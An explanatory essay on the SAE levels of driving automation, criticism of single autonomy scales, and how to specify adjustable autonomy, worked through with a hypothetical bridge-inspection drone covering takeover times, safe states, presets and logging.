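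A feature that can stop safely in some places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but not in others is at Level 3. SAE notes that the car may also have a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on after an unanswered request to take over. But SAE places this strategy outside the taxonomy, so a Level 3 car that simply switched off would still meet the definition.

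### Two different features at Level 3

Two hypothetical features show how much can vary within one level. Both do all the driving on motorways and rely on the driver to take over on request. The braking distances are for a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Time allowed for takeover | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
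| Distance covered in that time at top speed | 167 m | 200 m |
| Braking distance from top speed | 23 m | 93 m |
| Driver monitoring | A camera detects closed eyes and triggers an alarm | A sensor detects whether someone is in the seat |
| Response to an unanswered request | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on | Switches off |
| SAE level | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a driver who is reading a message needs seven seconds to put the phone away, look around and take the wheel. Feature A leaves three seconds to spare. Feature B switches off one second before the driver is ready, and at top speed the car travels 33 metres in that second with nobody in control. If the driver nods off, the alarm in the first car would probably wake them, but the second car would detect only that someone was in the seat.

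If the manufacturers stated the operating conditions along with the level, as SAE recommends, a buyer would learn about the difference in speed. The buyer still wouldn't learn how long the driver has to take over, how the car checks on the driver, or what it does if the driver doesn't respond, all of which a driver switching from the first car to the second needs to know.

Better monitoring would not entirely solve the problem. Inagaki points out that at Level 2 a camera can check whether the driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is paying attention to it. At Level 3 the driver is free to look elsewhere, so where the driver looks is a poor test of readiness. And if the system determines that the driver is unfit to take over, it still needs a way to handle the situation that prompted the takeover request.

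### Whether the levels lead to unsafe cars

Canellas and Haga go further in *Unsafe At Any Level*, arguing that the levels themselves contribute to fatal crashes. They start with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, despite several warnings from the car. By 2020, automated vehicles had been involved in six fatal crashes, five of which involved a Tesla at Level 2.

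Canellas and Haga argue that researchers could have predicted these crashes. At Level 2, the driver does whatever part of the driving task the system does not. Engineers call this leftover allocation, and its weakness is that the leftover tasks may not add up to a job a person can do. The driver has to watch a machine that is nearly always right, decide when to switch it off, and take full control immediately if it goes wrong. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long.

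They compare the driver to one member of a two-person team. Only the other member has the instructions, and that member may stop work at any time without notice. The driver then has to finish the job at once and takes all the blame if it fails.

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), from MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports, support this argument in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* by listing the driver's tasks at each level. With no automation, the driver has five tasks: controlling speed, steering, watching the surroundings, watching the condition of the car, and responding to emergencies. At Level 2 the system takes over speed and steering, but the driver must also check the automation, respond to its messages and decide when conditions are suitable for it, which brings the driver's total to six.

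A count of tasks doesn't measure effort, and many drivers find motorway driving easier with a Level 2 assistant than without one. But the list shows that a higher level can give the driver new duties, as advocates of coactive design would expect. Seppelt and colleagues also doubt that the driving task divides as neatly as J3016 implies. A driver who is responsible for responding to a cyclist has to steer or brake to do so, even though steering and braking are officially the system's job.

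SAE responds to the charge of causing unsafe designs by saying that J3016 "imposes no requirements" and makes no judgement about performance. J3016 does not discourage carmakers from giving Level 2 drivers better support. SAE also notes that driver monitoring is useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, and that some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising.

Canellas and Haga make a good case that Level 2 features can be dangerous, but a weaker case that the SAE levels are to blame. Carmakers might have sold the same features without the levels. To show that the scale made a difference, one would need evidence of how carmakers made their decisions, such as records showing that engineers left out a driver-facing camera because the definition of Level 2 did not mention one.

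The levels are more likely to have had an influence through regulation. In 2020, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Because manufacturers assign the levels themselves, a company could keep a feature at Level 2 and avoid formal regulation by making the driver officially responsible, however little the driver had to do. This would be a reason for regulators to consider what a feature does and how people use it, as well as its level.

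### What the public understands

SAE intended J3016 to be useful in the media and public discussion as well as in engineering, so public misunderstanding counts against it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. The Alliance welcomed SAE's redesigned chart of the levels but asked about further changes to the standard or its supporting materials.

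The letter includes no data, and the levels may not be the main cause of the confusion. Seppelt and colleagues cite earlier research in which consumers gave automation too much responsibility because of its name alone. Few buyers read J3016, but all of them see the feature's name, which the Alliance's members choose.

There is also evidence that owners misuse the features. *Unsafe At Any Level* cites a 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in which McDonald, Carney and McGehee questioned 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance. Many were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system was on, and the researchers thought this might show that they did not understand its limits. But some may have understood the limits and taken the risk anyway. The finding concerns the features, not the levels, so it can't show that a different scale would have made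 these owners more careful.

Seppelt and colleagues tested the levels more directly. In July 2018, 292 people completed their online survey, though the researchers excluded some responses from the analysis. The survey compared SAE's six terms and definitions with three sets of alternatives in plainer language. One set used "supervised driving" in place of "partial driving automation" and "driverless" in place of "full driving automation". In the first two rounds, half the participants saw the SAE terms and half saw an alternative set. In the third round, everyone saw an alternative set.

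The plainer terms were not clearly better than SAE's, which is a little surprising because the SAE definitions in the survey were full of phrases such as "lateral and longitudinal vehicle motion control subtasks". With both sets of terms, people were best at telling apart the extremes, where either the person or the car does everything. The intermediate categories may therefore be hard to understand in any wording.

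The survey's participants may have known more about cars than the average buyer, because the researchers recruited them through notices online and on the websites of the AgeLab and a university transport centre. The alternative definitions also had problems. In "supervised driving", the technology performs all the driving tasks, including monitoring the road, but a human still has to supervise it, so readers could reasonably be unsure what the human is supposed to do.

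### "Driving" or "riding", and other replacements

Because people understood the extremes best, Seppelt and colleagues proposed telling consumers only whether they are "driving", which requires them to stay engaged in some part of the task, or "riding", which does not. They offered this as a safe choice until researchers had developed and tested better ways to educate the public.

The proposal has the great advantage of being easy for drivers to remember. If "riding" began at Level 3, it would also put the dividing line where the Alliance reports the most confusion. But Level 3 doesn't fit neatly into either "riding" or "driving", because the person can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. Calling it "driving" would be the cautious choice, though carmakers would then find it hard to justify charging extra for it.

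Some Level 4 features are also hard to classify. Seppelt and colleagues also define riding as using technology that can operate without a driver in the vehicle. A Level 4 motorway feature lets the person in the driver's seat sleep until the exit, but that person must drive the rest of the way home. By this definition the person is driving, even though the other definition counts them as riding. The survey compared sets of six terms, so it is only indirect evidence that people would understand a scheme with two.

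*Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, published by PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, also starts from the driver's point of view. It would classify vehicles by how drivers and organisations will use them rather than by their technology. Like Inagaki, its author prefers "modes" to "levels", and notes that a higher SAE level is not necessarily safer.

These proposals are mainly for the public, and engineers would still need a more detailed vocabulary. A carmaker can tell a buyer "you are driving" and still use J3016 to tell a supplier exactly which functions the system must perform. The two kinds of description conflict only if the carmaker advertises the engineering level as a guide to how buyers should behave.

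### The levels in 2026

Despite the criticism, SAE International has extended the levels to vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025). The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes an equivalent version, began work on a successor in 2023 but have not released it.

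Regulators have been writing safety rules for automated driving. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation was approved in June, and its *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports a mandatory Chinese standard in August.

Companies still use the levels to describe whole vehicles. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, PlusAI plans to put "factory-built Level 4 heavy-duty trucks" into commercial service in 2027. SAE would prefer "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system), though the shorter phrase does little harm if the truck has only one automated driving feature.

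PlusAI also publishes a figure for the readiness of its safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The figure was 93.4 percent for the first half of 2026. The SAE level does not measure this progress, because a feature designed for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 from its first test drive, even with a test driver at the wheel.

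## Specifying adjustable autonomy without a single scale

An engineer who rejects a single scale of levels still has to specify what a machine may do and when a person can step in. If the machine's autonomy is adjustable, the specification has to cover each setting and the changes between settings, because a design that is safe at every setting can still fail while switching between them.

*Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024) gives two reasons for building machines with adjustable autonomy. People struggle to stay focused while monitoring a robot, and a robot with fixed goals may fail in unforeseen conditions. A hypothetical drone inspecting road bridges would face both problems. Its pilot might lose focus after watching concrete for an hour, and its radio link might then fade unexpectedly behind a steel pier.

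The drone has four functions: choosing a route, avoiding obstacles such as cables, classifying the defects in its photographs, and ordering the road closed if a defect looks dangerous. A pilot is responsible for the first two and a bridge engineer for the last two. Each function has its own scale with three settings. At "manual", a person does the work. At "machine-with-approval", the drone proposes an action and waits for consent, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. At "machine-then-report", it acts and reports afterwards, which is level 7. The critics' ordering problem arises only when someone combines the four settings into one number.

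### What the specification contains

If the critics are right, the specification needs at least the parts in this table. The second column gives the drone's entries for obstacle avoidance, and the other functions would need their own.

| Part of the specification | Entry for obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| Permitted allocations | All three settings on a fast link, but only machine-then-report on a slow one |
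| Who may change the setting, and on what trigger | The pilot at any time on a fast link, and the drone when the link becomes slow |
| Forbidden combinations | Manual avoidance while the drone chooses its route without approval |
| What people must see, anticipate and be able to direct | Whether the pilot or the drone is avoiding obstacles, when that will change, and how to stop the drone |
| Time needed and time available | How long the pilot needs to take over, and how long the drone can fly safely in the meantime |
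| Safe state if nobody takes over | Hovering in space that the drone knows is clear |
| Records and tests | A log of every change and its cause, and tests that include unanswered requests |

An interdependence analysis can supply much of the first row because it records who can do each part of the work. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers some of the other rows. It addresses whether people can observe a system's state, how control is transferred and what resources that takes, and how the system handles uncertainty during the transfer.

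Johnson and colleagues, who worked on adjustable autonomy for years, say that the main challenge is to identify "what to adjust and when to adjust it". Listing who does what in each situation is not enough, because a change to one function can affect the rest of the system in ways that are hard to predict.

Suppose the bridge engineer is busy and moves defect classification from approval to machine-then-report, but leaves closure orders at approval. The engineer used to check every crack before deciding whether to close the road. Now the drone's closure request may be the first the engineer hears of a crack, so the approval is a weaker check even though its setting hasn't changed. The specification could deal with this by requiring every closure request to include the photographs and allow enough time to look at them.

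*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes designs by which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how, why and when. The "how" can be a switch with fixed positions or a continuous adjustment, such as changing the distance the drone keeps from the concrete. The "why" can be to prevent trouble or to correct it. For example, if the drone's map shows that a pier will block the signal, the drone can take over obstacle avoidance before it flies behind the pier, instead of waiting for the link to fade.

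They take the aspects that can change from earlier work, including *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 2004 chapter by Bradshaw, Feltovich and others. A designer can adjust a machine's permissions, obligations or capabilities. The drone might have permission to fly under the bridge, an obligation to photograph every bearing, and the capability to connect to the electronic road signs. Some of these ways to limit a machine are stronger than others. The roads authority that owns the drone could forbid it to close the road without approval, but a software fault might make it break that rule. If only the engineer's computer is connected to the signs, the fault can't close the road.

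### One dial for four functions

With three settings for each of four functions, the drone has 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The roads authority rules out machine-then-report for closure orders, because a closure can send an ambulance on a long detour and the drone has no information about ambulances. This leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations.

The authority also rules out manual avoidance when the drone chooses its route without approval, because the pilot would have to steer around cables without knowing where the drone would go next. Six of the 54 combinations include this pairing (three classification settings times two closure settings), so 48 remain.

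Now suppose the manufacturer gives the drone a single dial that changes all four functions together. The low setting puts them all at manual, medium at approval, and high at machine-then-report. High is forbidden because it would let the drone close the road, so the dial can select only two of the 48 permitted combinations.

On a slow link, the dial can't reach any of the allowed combinations. If the drone flies at 2 metres per second and can detect a thin cable from 5 metres away, it has 2.5 seconds to avoid it. A pilot who is already watching takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the drone needs 0.5 seconds to brake. That leaves 0.5 seconds for the picture to reach the pilot and the command to come back. If the link takes longer than that, manual avoidance and waiting for approval are both too slow. Avoidance then has to be set to machine-then-report, which leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.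 The dial only uses that setting for avoidance at its high position, which the authority has forbidden.

| Rule added | Combinations left | Reached by the dial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 3 |
| No machine-then-report for closure orders | 54 | 2 |
| No manual avoidance with machine-then-report routing | 48 | 2 |
| Slow link, so avoidance must be at machine-then-report | 18 | 0 |

A defender of scales could object that this dial is unusually bad. A better one would move one function at a time, beginning with avoidance. It could start with every function manual, then make two moves each for avoidance, classification and routing and one for closure, for a total of eight positions including the start. All eight are permitted, and six still work on a slow link.

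Eight is also the most positions any such dial could have if each position has to automate every function at least as much as the one before. The dial leaves out the other 40 combinations. For instance, the engineer might want to classify defects personally but let the drone choose its own route, because it is good at finding its way but poor at telling a crack from a stain. On a dial that automates classification before routing, the drone can't choose its own route unless it also classifies the defects.

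The authority could also respond to the slow link by reducing the drone's speed. At 1 metre per second, the drone has 5 seconds before it reaches the cable, so the pilot could avoid it manually even with a link delay of about 3 seconds. The inspection would take longer, but the pilot could keep control. The authority can consider this option only if the specification includes speed as well as settings.

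### Changing a setting in flight

The authority can write rules for 20 kinds of change instead of separate rules for all 48 combinations. Routing, avoidance and classification can each change in six ways, from any of three settings to either of the other two. Closure has only two settings, so it can change in two ways. For each kind of change, the authority can specify who may make it and what triggers it.

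The experiments on adjustable autonomy give some help with these rules. Army pilots understood a changeover better when it needed their consent, and people responded worst when a machine took over after their own performance dropped. The drone should therefore ask first wherever there is time. But when the link is fading, the question might arrive too late, so the drone takes over avoidance immediately and then informs the pilot.

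Link delays also fluctuate. If the drone took over whenever the delay rose above 0.5 seconds and gave control back whenever it fell below, the pilot might gain and lose control several times a minute. A better rule would keep the drone in control until the delay had stayed below, say, 0.3 seconds for half a minute, and then let the pilot choose whether to take over.

Forbidding certain combinations of settings can also keep a pilot from taking control in an emergency. Suppose the drone is choosing its route and avoiding obstacles, with both functions set to machine-then-report, when the pilot sees a cable that the drone has missed and grabs the controls. If this changes only the avoidance setting, the result is manual avoidance with unapproved routing, which is forbidden. Software that simply enforced the rule would reject the change, and the drone would hit the cable. The specification should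 instead require that taking the controls switches both functions to manual at once.

Two people can also create a forbidden combination by accident. When routing and avoidance are both set to approval, the pilot might take over avoidance in the same second that a supervisor with access to the same controls lets the drone choose its own route. Each change is allowed on its own but not with the other, so the software has to accept one and refuse the other, and both people need to know which it accepted.

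The requirements of coactive design (observability, predictability and directability) apply throughout a change. When obstacle avoidance passes from the drone to the pilot, the requirements might be as follows.

| | The pilot must see | The pilot must anticipate | The pilot must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Where the drone is, what is near it and why it wants to hand over | How long the drone can keep avoiding obstacles | Accept, refuse, or make the drone stop |
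| During | Who is avoiding obstacles at this moment | When control will pass | Cancel the handover |
| After | That the controls respond, and how the other three functions are set | What the drone will do if the pilot lets go of the controls | Hand avoidance back |

The drone also needs information about the pilot. Before it gives up control, it has to detect that someone is steering, and pressing an "OK" button is weak evidence of that.

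Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save any mental effort if a person must stay aware of everything it is doing and why. He proposes that what people delegate should determine what the machine reports to them. If the pilot has told the drone to stay away from the railway side of the bridge, the pilot needs to know at once that wind is pushing it there, but doesn't need a message about every small correction that keeps it on course. This fits the Army experiment, in which a display with constant explanations increased the pilots' workload.

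### Ten seconds needed, six available

A pilot who isn't watching the drone needs far longer than 1.5 seconds to react. Suppose the link is fast, the drone is avoiding obstacles by itself, and the pilot is helping the engineer with a photograph. Low sun then blinds the drone's depth camera. The drone's map shows clear space for the next 12 metres, so at 2 metres per second it can fly safely for another 6 seconds.

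In simulator trials, the pilot has needed 10 seconds to take over: 2 to notice an alert, 5 to work out where the drone is and what is near it, and 3 to pick up the controls and start steering. However clear the alert is, the pilot cannot take over in the time available, and the drone would fly for 4 seconds with nobody avoiding obstacles.

The drone must therefore not depend on the handover. When it can no longer avoid obstacles, it must stop within the space known to be clear, hover there, and keep control until it detects that the pilot is flying. The pilot can then take 10 seconds or a minute to start flying. Inagaki and Sheridan's best takeover design for cars uses the same principle.

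Alternatively, the authority could provide for slowing to 1.2 metres per second, so that the 12 metres of clear space would last 10 seconds. But that leaves no margin, and if 10 seconds is the pilots' average, many handovers would take longer. A designer would need a handover time that nearly all pilots can meet when they are tired and looking elsewhere. Slowing down is therefore a useful addition to a safe state but a poor replacement for one.

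Methnani and colleagues say that a system has to allow for people who don't respond to a request. They add that handing over a decision requires someone capable, available and authorised to make it, and that the delay must not cause too much harm. The drone's pilot is capable and authorised, but isn't available for 10 seconds.

A safe state such as hovering can be unsafe in the wrong place. A drone that hovers until its battery runs out could fall onto a busy road and kill someone. The specification might therefore limit hovering to two minutes, after which the drone retraces its path and lands at a point the pilot chose before take-off. This works only if the drone can still measure its position without the depth camera, so the authority has to check that a failure that disables the camera would not also disable positioning.

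The four functions also need different safe states. If the drone finds a dangerous crack and the engineer doesn't answer the closure request, hovering doesn't protect drivers on the bridge, because the rule against automatic closure keeps the road open until a person acts. The authority can reduce this risk by sending the request to a second engineer after one minute and to the traffic control room after two. It can't remove the risk without letting the drone close the road itself, so the authority has to decide whether an unnecessary closure is worse than a late one.

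### Records, tests and responsibility

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy, their preferred term for adjustable autonomy, is a way to ensure meaningful human control. Having a person present isn't enough, because that person may lack the information to make a sensible decision or have no influence over the parts of the system that matter. A system with variable autonomy works properly only if its designers decide in advance who does what, who may take over, and what each person needs to know. These decisions also make it possible to trace an action to someone accountable for it.

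They apply the argument to Apple's credit card, which used a lending system from Goldman Sachs. Some men received much higher credit limits than their wives, even though some of the wives had better credit scores. Customers who complained were told that an algorithm had made the decision and that they couldn't challenge it. New York's financial regulator did not conclude that the companies had discriminated unlawfully against women, but it criticised their lack of transparency and poor response to appeals.

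Methnani and colleagues would have given trained employees defined roles, access to the reasons for each decision, and the authority to take over when a customer objected. This would probably have helped, but mostly because of the roles, information and authority, which a company could also provide for a system with fixed autonomy. And a company could build a system that constantly transfers control between people and the machine without defining any roles. Adjustable autonomy therefore doesn't ensure meaningful human control by itself, though specifying it well requires much of the same work as establishing that control. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, treat the link between the two as something researchers still have to verify.

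For the drone, traceability means recording each change of setting, what triggered it, who approved it, how long they took and what their screen showed. If the log contained only the engineer's name beside a closure order, an investigator couldn't tell whether the engineer had seen the photographs. TU Delft's AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control, published in *AI and Ethics*, adds that people who make decisions with moral implications should be aware of their responsibility for them. An engineer who thinks the approval button only confirms receipt of a message doesn't meet this condition, even if the log is complete.

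Some tests need no people. Within the 48 permitted combinations, 312 possible changes move only one function, and a simulator could run them all to check that none leads to a forbidden combination. It could also make two changes at once, or cut the link halfway through a change.

Other tests need pilots and engineers. The authority should measure takeover times when the pilot is busy with something else, and find out what happens when nobody answers. It should also plant some false closure requests, such as one with a photograph of a harmless stain labelled as a crack. Like Anthropic's test with planted commands, this would show whether people consider a request before approving it.

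### Too many settings to keep track of

The more settings a machine has, the harder it is for people to know which ones are active. A pilot with four separate switches has to remember four settings, instead of the one on a three-position dial. As a rough illustration, suppose pilots are right about any one setting, whether a dial or a switch, 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. They would be right about all four switches only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 percent of the time.

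Asiana flight 214 shows how serious this kind of mode confusion can be. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Levels of Automation* that users can distinguish only a limited number of modes and that too many can dangerously confuse them. They conclude that designers shouldn't offer every level that is technically possible, which is a good reason not to give the drone's pilot four switches.

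A common answer is to offer a few named presets, each of which sets all the functions at once. The roads authority might choose these three:

| Preset | Route | Avoidance | Classification | Closure order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close look | Manual | Approval | Approval | Manual |
| Routine survey | Report | Report | Approval | Approval |
| Weak signal | Approval | Report | Report | Approval |

Three presets offer only one more of the 48 combinations than the dial did. But the authority chose them to suit the work, and two of them are available on a slow link. They also don't have to be ranked, since the pilot doesn't need to know whether "Weak signal" is higher or lower than "Routine survey".

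Presets leave out combinations that nobody anticipated. Suppose the signal fades while the drone is deep inside the bridge's steelwork, and the pilot wants to guide it out by hand, one short move at a time, while it avoids the beams by itself. This combination is permitted, but no preset includes it. The manufacturer could let the pilot change one function within a preset and display the result as "Weak signal, manual route". That would bring back some of the flexibility that presets remove, but also some of the confusion. A rarely used option can be worth the added confusion, as the IHMC team found with its joint control.

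A delegation "play" also reduces the number of decisions, but it does so by naming a task that the person and the machine both understand, as a coach does when calling a play in sport. A preset instead fixes who does each kind of work. Miller and Parasuraman developed the idea of plays in their 2007 paper *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes an earlier prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The user picks a mission such as "airfield denial" and supplies a target, a home base and two meeting points. The software works out the rest, so the user can produce a plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

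Users who want more control can go into the plan and choose the aircraft, the route or how each aircraft takes off. They can stop at any level of detail and hand the unfinished plan back to the software. If the plan is impossible, for example because there isn't enough fuel on board to reach the target, the software has to report this.

Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, and the bridge pilot could combine them. The pilot could give the drone a goal (have pictures of every bearing on pier 3), a plan (fly up the north face and down the south), something to avoid (the railway side), something to include (the expansion joint), or a priority (sharp pictures matter more than a short flight). The prototype supported only plans and things to include.

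Plays have some experimental support. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They used plays, steered the robots from point to point, or did both. The researchers concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. However, a game with simulated robots is very different from inspecting a real bridge, and plays work best in the situations their designers had in mind. If a lorry has hit the bridge and left it leaning, "inspect pier 3" may no longer match the pilot's expectations or the software's assumptions.

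The specification also has to define the drone's authority for each play, just as it does for each preset. For "inspect pier 3", it must state whether the drone may start as soon as the pilot calls the play or must show its plan first, and whether the drone may order a closure.

### Levels inside a larger framework

Several researchers still use levels, but for a narrower purpose. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes delegation with three dimensions. Abstraction is how broad a task the machine takes on, authority is how freely it may decide, and aggregation is how many resources it controls. A travel agent who books a whole trip has a broader task than one who books a single flight. The agent has more authority if the customer doesn't have to approve the tickets, and more resources if the customer sets a spending limit of $5,000 instead of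 $100.

Miller's scheme has seven categories of authority, from none to full, which resemble Sheridan and Verplank's levels. But a supervisor sets authority separately for each part of a task and for each resource. For example, a commander might let a machine use the company's own drone freely but require it to ask before using the battalion's. Policy can also limit authority, such as through a standing rule that a human must approve every release of weapons. The roads authority's rule about closure orders is another such limit.

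Miller still says that the level of automation rises if any of the three dimensions rises. This brings back the ordering problem, but the scheme works without a ranking because a designer only needs to know what authority the machine has over each task. Miller also warns that a right to override may be of little use if the person can't intervene in time or if intervening makes the system unstable.

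*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent framework from the Dutch research organisation TNO, based on an eight-level scale that NASA developed for spacecraft. The framework names each level, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, and states whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. The researchers designed displays for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats at levels 4 and 6 and showed them to two naval experts, who preferred different levels in different situations.

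The team responded with a design that mixes the levels. The boats gather and interpret information mostly at level 6, people have more say in decisions, and safety-critical actions require human approval. The crew can switch some actions between human approval and automatic execution, but the designers can lock critical ones so that nobody can make them automatic during a mission. Two more experts evaluated this version and again preferred different levels for different steps. The four experts' preferences are enough to show that using one level for everything suited this work poorly, but van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully evaluated the expected benefits. They also list mode confusion as a disadvantage.

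The boat's autonomy settings also show why a named level still needs a precise definition. The setting called "human-approved execution" lets the boat act after a person approves or after a visible countdown runs out. In the second case, the person has had a chance to veto the action but hasn't consented to it. If the bridge drone used the same definition, an engineer's failure to respond while away would count as approval to close a road. The specification therefore has to state what silence means for every action.

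Flemisch and colleagues consider levels valuable to engineers, who need to know which functions a machine must have, but insufficient for users, who experience modes and the transitions between them. They design these modes and transitions using patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems. Their best-known example comes from horse riding, where a rider uses a tight rein to direct the horse closely and a loose rein to let it find its own way. Applied to a car, this gives the driver two modes that are easy to picture, although the engineers may be using several levels and many functions to provide them.

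This division would suit the bridge drone. Its engineers could describe each function with the three settings, while the pilot would see only "Close look", "Routine survey" and "Weak signal". The two descriptions have to stay consistent. If a software update changed what the drone does on a weak signal but kept the mode's name, pilots would still rely on the drone to respond as it did before.

### When one scale is enough

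A single scale works well for a single function. A rule that the drone may never go above the approval level for closure orders is short, and an inspector can check it. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels are useful for designing highly automated systems, but their main examples are whole control rooms, and limiting one kind of order from one machine is a much less demanding use of a scale.

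A designer can check whether a single scale is enough for a whole machine by listing the permitted combinations of settings. The scale loses nothing if the combinations can be ordered so that each one automates every function at least as much as the one before. Suppose the roads authority also owns a simpler drone that only takes photographs. Its flight software handles routing and obstacle avoidance together, so both are manual, both need approval, or both are at machine-then-report. A three-position dial covers all of these combinations, so the pilot doesn't need four pages of rules about them.

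If the manufacturer later let the pilot choose the route by hand while the drone avoided obstacles on its own, that would be a fourth combination. It would automate routing less than the dial's middle position does and obstacle avoidance more, so it could not be placed above or below that position.
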